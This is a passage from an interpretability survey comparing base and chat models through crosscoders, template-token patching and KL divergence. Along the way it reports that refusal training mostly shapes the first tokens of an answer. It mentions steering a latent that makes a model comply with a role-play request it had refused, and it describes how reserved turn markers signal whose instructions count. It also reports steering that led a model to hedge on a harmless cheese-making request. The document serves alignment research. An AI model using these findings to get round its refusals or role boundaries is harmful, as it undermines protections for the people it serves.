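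The two crosscoders differed in more than text format. The one by Kissane and colleagues has 16,384 latents, while the later one's numbering runs past 72,000, so it is more than four times as wide. If the number of chat-only latents grew in proportion to width, 265 would become roughly 1,170, still well short of 3,176, but there is no particular reason to expect proportional growth. Shared latents are more useful to a crosscoder, so a small dictionary may fill up with them and leave little room for latents exclusive to one model. The web text also came from different collections, and the earlier crosscoder was somewhat sparser, with an average of 81 latents firing per token against about 100.

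The size of the drop also suggests that the template is not the only cause. If 40% of the 3,176 latents fired mainly on template tokens, and all of that 40% disappeared without the official template, about 1,900 would remain, but the actual number is 265. This calculation is rough because the 40% comes from the BatchTopK crosscoder, but it suggests that width and the other differences account for much of the drop. A clean test would be to train two crosscoders of the same width on the same conversations and change only the format.

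The change of format also left the turn structure in place, even though both models were given plain text with no special tokens to mark the turns. Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of exclusive latents and picked the most interesting, but two of them fire where the speaker changes. Latent 2325, on the chat side, appears to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. Latent 12698, on the base side, appears to fire as the assistant starts to respond.

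## Why the two models differ at template tokens

Unfamiliar tokens could explain many of the latents that fire mainly on template tokens in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder. They cannot explain the latents that Kissane and colleagues found at changes of speaker, because the speaker labels there were plain text, which was familiar to both models.

The difference at these tokens has three main explanations, and more than one can apply to the same token. The base model may have seen the markers rarely or never, which would make its activations there more or less arbitrary (unfamiliarity). The chat model may use the tokens just before its answer to summarize the request (aggregation). Tuning may also have taught the chat model that the markers show who is speaking, and therefore whose instructions to follow (role signalling).

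| Explanation | Where the models should differ most | What the difference should depend on | If ordinary text replaces the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | at the reserved markers | mostly the marker itself | it should shrink |
| Aggregation | between the message and the answer | what the user asked | it should reappear at whatever tokens stand there |
| Role signalling | at the reserved markers | who is speaking | it should shrink |

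A reserved marker is a vocabulary entry that developers set aside for a purpose such as marking turns. In the Gemma template, start_of_turn and end_of_turn are reserved, while "user", "model" and the line breaks are ordinary tokens that are common in the base model's training data. Only two of the five template tokens between the user's last word and the answer are reserved. If the two models differ because the reserved markers are unfamiliar to the base model, the difference should be larger at those two tokens than at the other three.

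The template tokens that open a conversation help distinguish the explanations. A Gemma activation cannot depend on later tokens, so each model's activations at the first start_of_turn, "user" and line break are the same whatever the user writes next. A difference between the models at these positions could come from unfamiliarity or role signalling, but not from aggregation of the request.

### Markers the base model never learned

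Every token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, a learned vector that represents it at the input to the network. Training adjusts an embedding mainly when its token occurs in the text. If developers add a marker to the vocabulary but leave it out of the base model's training data, the marker's embedding may stay close to its initial value.

*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem et al., 2026) describes an extreme case in Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, a family of NVIDIA models that can write by filling in masked tokens over several passes. NVIDIA built these models from the Ministral 3 base models. The two Nemotron turn markers occupy vocabulary slots that Ministral uses for an image placeholder and for padding, and only chat tuning trains them as turn markers. In the 8B base model, both embeddings are exactly zero, so the opening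 and closing markers are identical at the input.

When Qin and colleagues gave this base model the chat template, it could not tell where the user's turn ended. It wrote the role labels out as plain text and repeated them. Its benchmark scores, in percent, changed a lot:

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 77.4 | 4.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 82.0 | 13.2 |
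| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.3 | 9.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 28.2 | 21.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 51.2 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 64.7 | 78.2 |

The chat version of the model scored 73.8 on HumanEval. Tuning appears to have raised programming ability by 68.9 points if the base model is tested in the chat template, but lowered it by 3.6 points if the base model is tested on a plain prompt. Qin and colleagues attribute the low template scores to a missing interface and use the plain prompt as their baseline, because the template baseline would inflate the gains they report.

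The maths scores went up, so the template did not simply break the model. The turn markers were blank, but the role names beside them were ordinary words, which may have been enough to make the text look like a question and answer. This is a guess, but it is a reason to examine reserved markers and role names separately.

Another test by Qin and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the embeddings. They added the weight changes from Ministral's instruction tuning to the Nemotron base model, leaving the two turn-marker embeddings at zero. They then tested this same model on 20 IFEval prompts in two formats. With the Nemotron template, it scored 17.9 and got stuck in a loop in 12 of the 20 answers. With Ministral's own instruction markers, whose embeddings had received the tuning update, it scored 60.8 and looped once. The sample is small, but someone who tested only the Nemotron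 template would have concluded that the model could barely follow instructions.

The base version of DreamReasoner, another diffusion language model, had a similar problem. DreamReasoner's template wraps the answer in markers for a thinking section. The base model had never been trained on these markers, and it repeated them until it reached the output limit.

A template token with a zero embedding still gets a nonzero activation in later layers, because attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, brings in content from other tokens. Attention normally weights those tokens by how well they match the current one. A zero vector matches all of them equally, so unless the network adds constant terms, the first layer takes a plain average over every token the template token can attend to. The resulting activation depends on the conversation, but training has not made it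 useful.

To a crosscoder, such an activation could easily make a latent look chat-specific. Suppose the base model's activation at a marker points in a direction unrelated to the one the chat model uses. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries per activation, and the cosine similarity of two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2304}} = \frac{1}{48} \approx 0.02$$

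A latent that fired mainly at that marker would then pass Latent Scaling easily. This is a limiting case, because real activations are not random and the two models share most of what they learned.

### What happened with Llama and Gemma

When Minder and colleagues repeated their work on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, they reported that these models, unlike the Gemma models, have very different embeddings for some template tokens, presumably between the base and chat versions. They therefore replaced three reserved markers with ordinary single tokens. They used two line breaks in place of the marker that opens a role name, and "####" in place of both the marker that closes the role name and the marker that ends a message.

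Chat-only latents remained after this change. The BatchTopK crosscoders, which produce few false latents, had 97 for the 8B model and 17 for the 1B model, compared with 134 for Gemma 2 2B. These counts don't measure how much the replacement removed, because the models differ in size and the 8B crosscoder allowed twice as many latents to fire per token. But mismatched embeddings at those three markers cannot have produced the latents that remained.

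The replacement gives the base model tokens it knows, but it gives the chat model a format that its tuning never used, in which one string replaces two different markers. If the chat model had learned to treat the original markers as signals of who is speaking, the replacement also removes some of that signal. A smaller difference between the models after the replacement would therefore be consistent with both explanations, that the original tokens were unfamiliar to the base model and that they signalled roles to the chat model.

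Gemma is harder to interpret because similar embeddings in the base and chat models might mean either that the base model had already learned the markers or that tuning barely changed two embeddings that were never very useful. Kissane and colleagues found that the official template often breaks the Gemma base model, which favours the second explanation. If the embeddings are nearly the same, most of the difference at layer 13 must come from how the earlier layers process them.

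Minder and colleagues also compared two models that had already been through general post-training with further-trained versions of each. They compared the Gemma 2 2B chat model with a version given further medical training, and a small reasoning model with a version given further reinforcement learning. Using BatchTopK, they found no latents exclusive to the later model in either pair. We would expect this if most chat-only latents form when a model is first trained on conversations. However, narrow fine-tuning probably changes less in general, and under all three explanations the difference should be smaller when both models have already been trained on the template.

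### A summary just before the answer

The template tokens after a user's message are a convenient place for a chat model to collect information. They can draw on the whole request, they come just before the answer, and they have little content of their own to represent. Some of the Gemma latents, such as the one that tracks the recipe length the user wants, behave as if the chat model uses the template tokens this way.

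*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied refusals in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. It matched harmful requests with harmless ones of the same token length and measured where the last template token attends. On harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the words of the request to the template tokens after it. In one part of Llama 3 8B, for example, it moved from the noun "tea" for a harmless request to the role name "assistant" for a harmful one.

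Strong attention to a token may have little effect on a model's output. Leong and colleagues therefore also replaced information available to the last template token with information from a harmless request. Replacing the information from the other template tokens shifted the model strongly towards complying, even when the change affected only a few attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention). Replacing the information from the request's own words had much less effect in most of the models. The model's assessment of the request seems to reach the last token largely through neighbouring template tokens, where it has already processed the request.

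They measured compliance with a linear probe, a simple readout that separates harmful from harmless requests using the model's final activation. It was about 98.7% accurate in cross-validation. The probe tracks the initial decision to comply or refuse, so this experiment gives little evidence about what happens later in a long answer. The experiment also covers only safety, and a model might handle the topic of a question or the language of the reply differently.

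An image generator provides some evidence from outside conversation. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines a model that draws pictures from the internal states of a Qwen language model. The prompt "An apple" supplies two content tokens, followed by five template tokens. The template tokens received 19% of the attention from image positions, and the content tokens received 4.6%. In one attention head, the template tokens' share was 99.8%. Tokens can receive a lot of attention without holding anything important, so these figures alone don't establish that the template tokens contain a summary of the prompt. The paper also intervenes on the text states, and concludes from the combined evidence that the template tokens do store and pass on the prompt's meaning.

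Minder and colleagues cite three 2024 studies for the view that template tokens hold summary information. The idea is therefore well supported for chat models, but it lacks a comparison with base models. Leong and colleagues tested only safety-tuned models. A base model must also gather relevant information at the end of a passage, because it predicts the next token from there. In ordinary prose, it might do so at a full stop or a line break.

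Aggregation can explain a difference between the two models only if tuning changed what information the model collects or where it collects it. Such a change is plausible for refusals, since training only to predict web text does little to teach a model to prepare a refusal after every dangerous question. It is less obvious for the length of a recipe, where tuning might only have taught the model to carry information from the word "lengthy" forward to the end of the message.

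### Markers as signals of who is speaking

In the Qwen3 models, the marker that opens a turn is a twelve-character string. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can encode this string as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones. Both encodings decode to the same text, but only the reserved token gives the model the embedding used at every real turn boundary during tuning.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a reserved token from that of its wording by spelling the marker out in ordinary tokens. This also makes the prompt longer, so they included a control that keeps the reserved tokens and adds the same number of extra tokens by splitting ordinary text elsewhere. In every pair of base and chat models they tested, the chat model preferred the reserved marker more strongly than its base model did. The template's text was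 the same throughout, so its wording cannot account for the change.

The preference for the reserved token over its spelled-out form grows with tuning, which suggests that the chat model has learned something specific to that token. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't predict this. It explains why the base model can't make good use of the token, but not whether the chat model gets more from it than from the spelled-out characters. The test with the modified Nemotron model is also consistent with this. That model had most of the weight changes needed to follow instructions, but it couldn't apply them reliably until its markers had usable embeddings.

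Still, the two explanations overlap. The chat model's trained embedding is the base model's untrained embedding after tuning, so a large change in preference may partly reflect how little the base model had learned before tuning. The result also concerns how models respond to markers and doesn't measure how many crosscoder latents this response produces.

The latents from the crosscoder with plain-text labels suggest that roles do not depend entirely on reserved tokens. A chat model can apparently detect a change of speaker from ordinary words and then treat the reserved marker as a stronger signal of that change.

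### Artefact or real product of training

If the two models differ at a template token because the base model was trained on too little text in the template, the difference is an artefact of the comparison. Tuning did change how the chat model handles that token, so the difference in activations is real, but it is not evidence of a new skill or value. It might disappear if the base model were trained on more text in the template.

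Chat models learn role signalling through training. A model that gives a reserved marker more weight than the same characters in ordinary text has learned something that can affect its behaviour, including whose instructions it follows. A latent for this role signalling would belong in an account of what tuning changed, but it would be wrong to interpret it as knowledge of the conversation's subject.

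Information aggregated at a template token may or may not be new to the chat model. If the base model already represents a request's harmfulness at the request's own words, tuning may only have made that concept available at the line break before the answer. If the base model has nothing like the chat model's decision to refuse, the latent at the template token may reflect a new disposition. Excluding all template tokens as formatting would exclude that latent too.

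The mixture of causes probably varies between model families, because developers treat their markers differently before chat tuning starts. The Nemotron 8B base model has zero embeddings for its turn markers, but the 3B base model from the same family does not. The embeddings for some markers are very different in Llama but not in Gemma. Unfamiliarity would matter even less if a developer included templated conversations in the base model's training data. Two families could therefore have the same number of chat-only latents for quite different reasons.

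Comparing the two models' marker embeddings is an easy first check because it requires no text or crosscoder. If the base model's embedding is zero or far from the chat model's, the base model may well be unfamiliar with that token. Similar embeddings are less informative because, as with Gemma, the base model may still handle the template badly.

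## What happens when activations are swapped at chosen token positions

Minder and colleagues used patching to find out which differences between the base and chat models' activations affect the models' predictions. In some runs they chose which latents to take from the chat model, and in others they chose the token positions at which to take its activations.

### Patching latents into base activations

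The test text was 512 conversations. The user requests came from an existing dataset, and the Gemma chat model wrote the answers. Both models read each conversation, and at every token Minder and colleagues did the following:

1. They took the base model's activation at layer 13.
2. For each latent in a chosen set, they subtracted its contribution to the base activation and added its contribution to the chat activation.
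3. They put the result in place of the chat model's own activation and ran the chat model's remaining layers.
4. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and that of the untouched chat model.

For a set of latents $S$, the patched activation is

$$\mathbf{h}_S = \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

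A chat-only latent has almost no base direction, so patching it mostly means adding its chat direction, multiplied by its firing strength. Where the latent doesn't fire, the activation doesn't change. If a latent fires almost entirely on template tokens, patching it therefore changes the layer-13 activations almost only at those tokens, though later layers can carry the effect to others.

If the set is empty, the chat model's later layers receive the plain base activation. The KL divergence in that case is the gap to close, and a patch's score is the share of it that the patch removes:

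$$\text{gap recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with the patch}}{\text{KL with no latents patched}}$$

This gap leaves out whatever tuning changed in the later layers, because every run uses the chat model's later layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) instead inserts a tuned model's activations into its base model's run on the same input. This tests whether the base model's later layers can use the information in those activations without the tuning that taught the chat model's later layers to use it.

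At each position, the patched model is also given the chat model's actual answer so far and predicts only the next token, so it never writes its own answer. A low KL divergence means it would continue the chat model's text much as the chat model would, which is easier than starting such a text from scratch.

### How much the latents recover

Patching all the latents recovered 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over response tokens 2 to 10. The rest of the gap remains because the patched activation still contains the base model's reconstruction error (the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct) instead of the chat model's.

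Minder and colleagues then tested whether the latents that look most specific to the chat model also matter most for its predictions. They ranked the matched sets of 3,176 latents from the two crosscoders and patched the top and bottom halves of each set separately. Over tokens 2 to 10, the more chat-specific half recovered 50% of the gap and the other half recovered 6%. Each half has 1,588 latents, about 2% of the dictionary, so a small part of the crosscoder does much of the work at the start of an answer. (The scores of two sets need not add up to the score of both together, because KL divergence does not grow in proportion to the change in the activation.)

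Ranking latents by relative norm difference identified the ones that mattered in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the L1 crosscoder. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Latent Scaling worked instead. We would expect this if most of the L1 crosscoder's apparent chat-only latents are not really chat-only.

A larger run with the L1 crosscoder, on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, gave qualitatively similar results. Other chat models wrote the answers in that dataset, so the pattern does not depend on testing with Gemma's own phrasing, though it could still depend on a style that chat models share.

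### Patching only the template tokens

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 67% of the chat-only latents have at least a third of their firings on template tokens. To see how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues ran a second kind of patch that doesn't use the crosscoder. They used the chat model's complete activation at every template token and the base model's activation everywhere else.

Patching only the template tokens gave a KL divergence of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over tokens 2 to 10, which is as good as or slightly better than patching the most chat-specific half of the latents. In a conversation with one question, only eight template tokens come before the answer. The answer tokens keep their base activations, so the patch can affect predictions there only through later layers' attention to those eight positions.

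The same mechanism explains why Minder and colleagues left out the first response token. A model predicts that token from its activation at the last template token. The template patch puts the chat model's own activation there, which almost guarantees that the prediction would be close to the chat model's. It would not be identical, because later layers also attend to the user's words, which have base activations. From the second response token onwards, each prediction starts from a base activation. Leaving out the first token makes the comparison with latent patching fairer, but it also discards a token at which the two models probably differ a lot.

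It is harder to say what share of the gap the template patch closes. Minder and colleagues give the KL divergence between the base and chat models as 0.482 over full responses and 1.69 over the early tokens. Using those as starting values gives the following:

| | Full responses | Tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| KL between the base and chat models | 0.482 | 1.69 |
| KL with the template patch | 0.239 | 0.507 |
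| Implied share of the gap recovered | 50% | 70% |

The 70% figure is probably too high. The most chat-specific half of the latents recovers 50% of the early gap, which would leave a KL divergence of about 0.85 if the gap started at 1.69. The template patch would then be much better than those latents, but it is described as only slightly better. A starting value of about 1.0 would fit that description. The 1.69 may compare the two complete models, while the percentages start from base activations that pass through the chat model's later layers. The full-response value of 0.482 could have the same problem. The template patch therefore recovers at least about half of the gap at the early tokens, but the exact figure is uncertain.

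### What the patched activations contain

The template patch shows that much of the difference affecting the models' predictions passes through a few token positions. But the patch copies all the information in the chat model's activations at those positions, including anything the model has computed about the request.

The template patch could well transfer a planned response length along with the signal that it is the model's turn to speak. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) trained a linear readout to predict response length from a chat model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models tested, the prediction was best about halfway through the layers. Layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B is at the same relative depth.

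A steering experiment by Minder and colleagues gives more direct evidence that such activations can carry content. They added a single latent's direction to the chat model's activations on the input tokens only, and had it answer "How do I make cheese?" With latent 70149, which fires on requests for harmful instructions, the model declined to give instructions and cited safety precautions. With latent 20384, which fires on stereotypes, it warned about harmful generalisations, though this took five times the steering strength. Both answers still went on to discuss cheese-making. The model gave different reasons for hesitating in each case, so neither latent is just a general signal to refuse. However, the experiment used only one prompt, and it steered the user's words as well as the template.

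The patch may also help by removing the base model's activations at the turn markers. If those tokens were rare or absent in the base model's training data, these activations may disrupt the chat model's later layers. Any reasonable replacement would then lower the KL divergence, even one that carried no information about the conversation.

Patching in template activations from a different conversation could separate these possibilities. Suppose the user asks for a cake recipe, and the patch uses the chat model's template activations from a request for a poem. If the KL divergence falls as far as before, the benefit comes from format, role or the removal of bad activations. If it falls much less, the template activations must carry information about the particular request. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses this kind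 of control for mathematical reasoning, patching activations from one problem into another to test whether they help reasoning in general or just carry the numbers from the first problem.

Testing whether token position matters requires a different control. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares its patches with patches to an equal number of randomly chosen attention heads. The equivalent here would be to patch eight ordinary tokens from the user's message. If patching them recovered nearly as much as patching the eight template tokens, it would be wrong to treat the template as special.

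Ordinary tokens must matter somewhat, because patching the template activations still leaves a KL divergence of 0.239 over full responses. Some of the chat model's processing of the user's words or of its own answer affects its predictions without passing through the template activations at layer 13.

### Why the models differ most at the start of an answer

The KL divergence of 1.69 over tokens 2 to 10 is about 3.5 times the full-response average. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had already reported this pattern in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured the KL divergence between chat models and their base models at each token of the answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

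They argue that training does little to change a model's later predictions. People who write example answers don't normally start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through, so the examples rarely show how to recover from a bad opening. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what it would have written next.

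*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It assumes that a base model tends to continue a text consistently with what came before. Predictions later in a refusal then have small gradients, meaning that small changes to the model's weights barely affect them, so training acts mainly on the refusal's first tokens.

Ordinary answers probably follow the same pattern. After a question about gardening, a base model might predict another question, a forum reply or an advertisement. Once the context includes "Certainly! Here are five tips", the model can predict fairly well what kind of text follows. Each prediction in the patching test comes after the chat model's real words, which make later tokens much easier to predict from the base activations.

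The concentration is not inevitable, though. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe, uses the average KL divergence at each token position $k$ to measure how deep the training goes:

$$\overline{\text{KL}}(k) = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k} \text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before position $k$, $D_k$ is the set of examples included at that position, and the two $\pi$ terms are the models' predictions. With this training, the divergence on safety prompts stayed high through the reasoning and final answer, while on general prompts it stayed very low. A curve like this is more informative than an average because it shows where the models differ.

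Differences at the start of a response can also have large effects. When Qi and colleagues made the Gemma 7B base model begin its answers to harmful requests with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base model could already continue a refusal but usually didn't start one on its own.

### How an opening can dominate the average

Suppose an invented answer has 100 tokens. The first ten are a stock opening phrase, with a KL divergence of 2.0 at each token. At token 60 the two models disagree about a fact, and the divergence is 1.0. At each of the other 89 tokens it is 0.1. The total is 20 + 1 + 8.9 = 29.9, so the mean is 0.299. The table shows the effect of three possible patches.

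| Effect of the patch | Mean KL afterwards | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the difference at the first ten tokens | 0.099 | 67% |
| Halves the difference at the 89 ordinary tokens | 0.255 | 15% |
| Removes the disagreement about the fact | 0.289 | 3% |

Mean divergence treats every unit of divergence as equally important, so a patch that supplies a stock opening scores much higher than one that corrects a factual error. Someone interested in knowledge would rank the correction higher.

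The real conversations appear to be less extreme. Nine tokens with a KL divergence of 1.69 each total about 15.2. If every answer had 100 tokens with an average KL divergence of 0.482, those nine tokens would supply 32% of the total of 48.2. With 300 tokens per answer, they would supply about 11%. So for long answers, the full-response scores that Minder and colleagues report mostly reflect later tokens. The scores for tokens 2 to 10 reflect only the opening, so the 50% that the most chat-specific latents recover there could come largely from stock phrases, from decisions such as whether to refuse, or from both.

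### An SAE trained on the difference

The crosscoder misses about 40% of the gap over full responses. *Delta-Crosscoder* attributes a similar weakness to existing crosscoder training objectives, which it considers too insensitive to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. Dumas and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations, often called a diff-SAE. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the basic form of such a network:

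$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \widehat{\Delta\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

This is an ordinary SAE with the difference $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ as its input. The firing strengths are $\mathbf{f}$, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned weights and offsets. Anything identical in the two models cancels out in the subtraction, so the dictionary doesn't need to represent it.

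Dumas and colleagues compared the methods by adding each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base activations and running the chat model's later layers on the result. In a second test, they added only the part of the difference that each method had failed to reconstruct.

| | Gap recovered by the reconstruction | Gap recovered by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| SAE on the difference | 88% | 30% |

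The crosscoder's error was therefore as useful for predicting the chat model's behaviour as its reconstruction was. The error of the SAE on the difference contained much less of this useful information. Having more latents doesn't fully explain the SAE's advantage, because a version with only 2,304 latents still recovered 82%, while the crosscoder has more than 70,000.

The SAE trained on the difference reconstructed only 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for an SAE trained on the chat model alone, though the comparison is loose because the inputs differ. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some of the difference between the models is noise that has no effect on behaviour and that the SAE does not reconstruct. This may also apply to template tokens, where an unfamiliar marker could give the base model a rather arbitrary activation. Some of that difference might be large and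 still have little effect on the answer.

The 88% is an average over tokens, so we can't tell from it where the recovered difference lies. An SAE that minimises squared error reduces its loss most by reconstructing large differences, so it may use many latents for the template if the models differ most there. Patching its reconstruction only at template tokens, and then only at the other tokens, would show how much of the 88% depends on each.

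### Choosing the tokens with the highest divergence

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda used an SAE on the difference in another way. They trained one with about 18,000 latents on the same two Gemma models and the same layer, but looked for interesting tokens before looking for interesting latents. They first picked a token at which the two models' predictions had a high KL divergence. For each latent, they then estimated how the divergence would change if they added a little of the latent's direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the base model's activation:

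$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}(\lambda,\mathbf{v})}\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount added. Adding a small amount of the latent with the most negative value should bring the base model closest to the chat model. Since this value is only a slope, they checked the result by adding the direction.

In one example, the user made an inappropriate request that involved translating a phrase. The chat model's reply contained the word "you" at a point where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. Adding the selected latent's direction raised the base model's probability for "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence. The base model translated the phrase in 92% of its attempts when it continued the reply from the quotation mark, compared with 71% when it continued from "you".

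Another latent reflected a real but much more trivial difference between the models, in polite phrasing. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda took a friendly greeting that broke off after "I'm here to help with any questions" and completed it 1,000 times using the base model's earlier layers and the chat model's later ones. The completion was "or concerns" 42% of the time. After they added the latent, this fell to 2%, and continuations such as "you have" and "you might" became common.

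Selecting positions by KL divergence probably favours openings and stylistic tokens. Qi and colleagues and Minder and colleagues both measured high divergence at openings. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes earlier research in which almost all the divergence between base and chat models fell on discourse markers, polite phrases and safety disclaimers, while the main content words stayed the same. The result might be different for questions on which the models disagree about facts.

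*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) provides weaker evidence. It lists the tokens to which a Llama base model gives a higher probability than a chat model does, and most of them are formatting, punctuation and structural tokens. But any two models with different probability distributions will produce such a list, and counting the tokens on it gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. The base model was also Llama 3.1 and the chat model Llama 3, so they differed in more than tuning.

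The choice of prompts can counteract some of this. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda made a small set of role-play requests and summed each latent's estimated effect over all the tokens of the chat model's answers. Subtracting the top latent's direction removed the role play from the answers, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request it had otherwise refused. This latent clearly does more than adjust an opening phrase. Within each answer, though, tokens with high divergence can still contribute most of the sum.

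A more basic problem is that KL divergence measures how much two models' next-token predictions differ, which may have little to do with how much that token matters. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their answers to school maths problems with each of their 20 most likely first tokens. The Gemma 4 31B base model spread its probability fairly widely across first tokens, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most likely one to 55.3% with the twentieth. The chat model put nearly all its probability on one token, but its accuracy was almost the same with all 20. The KL divergence between the two models can therefore be large at a token that makes almost no difference to whether the chat model solves the problem.

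## Response length, tone and markdown as sources of apparent differences

Many of the tokens on which base and chat models disagree affect only the style of a reply, for example by adding a polite opening, a heading or a bullet point. These stylistic differences are real effects of chat tuning, but it is a mistake to interpret them as new abilities or values.

Length and style can affect a comparison in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

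- A latent responds to the length or style that the user asked for, such as a one-paragraph answer.
- A latent tracks the style of the text so far, such as its bold headings or its jokes.
- One model's answers are longer, which shifts whatever a researcher averages or counts, even for latents that have nothing to do with style.

### Latents that respond to the request

Four of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues describe depend on the kind of answer the user wants: 54087 (rewriting), 10925 (summaries), 4622 (detail) and 69447 (length). Latent 69447 fires most strongly when the user asks for a paragraph.

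The length of the model's own answer can't explain how latents 4622 and 10925 respond, because the test prompts stop just before the answer begins. The chat model seems to represent the requested form before it starts writing, as the length readout in *One Token Away from Collapse* also suggests.

It is less certain exactly what each latent responds to. Latent 10925 might respond to requests for brevity rather than for summaries, since summaries are usually short. Asking for a long summary would help to distinguish these explanations. Latent 69447 might respond to the word "paragraph" rather than to a length, in which case "about five sentences" should activate it much less. Latent 51823, from the L1 crosscoder, fires more strongly on broad, conceptual questions than on specific ones. Broad questions tend to get longer answers, so this latent may also be related to length, although Minder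 and colleagues only mention breadth.

These latents reflect instruction following as well as style. A model that writes one paragraph when the user asks for one is following an instruction, which is much of what chat tuning is for. Researchers studying how models learn to follow instructions should therefore keep these latents in their analysis, though those looking for new knowledge or values could reasonably set them aside.

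The evidence consists of examples that people read by hand. Of the 15 BatchTopK latents that Minder and colleagues describe, these four respond to the requested form of the answer, so at least 3% of the 134 chat-only latents do. The 15 are not a random sample, so this does not show that about a quarter of all chat-only latents respond to form.

Latents 54087, 69447 and 10925 have the 5th, 10th and 11th highest relative norm differences of the 134, so at least three of the top eleven respond to the requested form. By reconstruction ratio, they rank only 29th, 89th and 51st. Counting how many of the explanations that Llama 3.3 70B wrote for the latents mention length, format or tone might give a better estimate.

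### Latents that track the style of the text

Latent 50586 fires after jokes or other humorous content. Its high template share may be due to it often firing at the end of a message that contains a joke.

To find latents that track style, one needs texts that differ in style and nothing else. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, built such texts for markdown, the symbols that chat models use to produce headings, lists and bold type. They were studying reward models, which score answers and which developers use to train chat models. Their method has four steps:

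1. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in markdown, then removed the markdown symbols without changing the words.
2. The reward model processed both versions, and a ready-made SAE converted its activations into latents.
3. For each latent, they averaged the firing strength over all tokens except special ones, such as the beginning-of-text marker, and subtracted the plain version's average from the markdown version's.
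4. They ranked the latents by how large and how consistent this difference was, and kept the top ten.

For pair $i$ and latent $j$, the difference and the ranking score are

$$d_{ij} = \bar{z}_j(\text{markdown}_i) - \bar{z}_j(\text{plain}_i), \qquad \text{score}_j = \frac{\bar{\mu}_j}{\bar{\sigma}_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{z}_j$ is the average firing strength, $\bar{\mu}_j$ is the mean difference over all pairs, $\bar{\sigma}_j$ is its spread, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The mean and the spread are on a scale from 0 to 1. A latent with differences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has the same mean as one with 0, 0 and 1.5, but scores higher because it responds to markdown in all three pairs.

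The latents that Sun and colleagues found make sense. One fires on the asterisks that mark bold type, in texts as different as a house advertisement and a blog post about a company's staff. Most of the top 100 candidates were in layers 1 to 3, but the search covered only layers 0 to 9 because the SAEs reconstructed later activations badly. We can therefore infer little from this about the middle layers where crosscoders usually operate.

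The SAEs in this experiment came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the base model must already represent markdown. The experiment did not compare base and chat models, but a crosscoder trained on both would probably classify a simple markdown detector as shared. If a markdown latent turned out to be chat-only, it would be worth checking whether it represents something more, such as a decision to start a list.

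Training on reward model scores may explain why chat models use so much markdown. Sun and colleagues tested how well six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B choose the better of two answers. On average, the reward models chose the correct answer 88% of the time when it had the better formatting, but only 46% of the time when the wrong answer did. A developer who trains a chat model on such scores will probably get more markdown even if the content doesn't improve.

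Suppressing the ten latents raised the 46% score by 7.3 points and lowered the 88% score by 5.1 points, closing about 30% of the gap. Formatting must therefore also affect the scores in other ways. When both answers had the same formatting, accuracy fell by only about one point.

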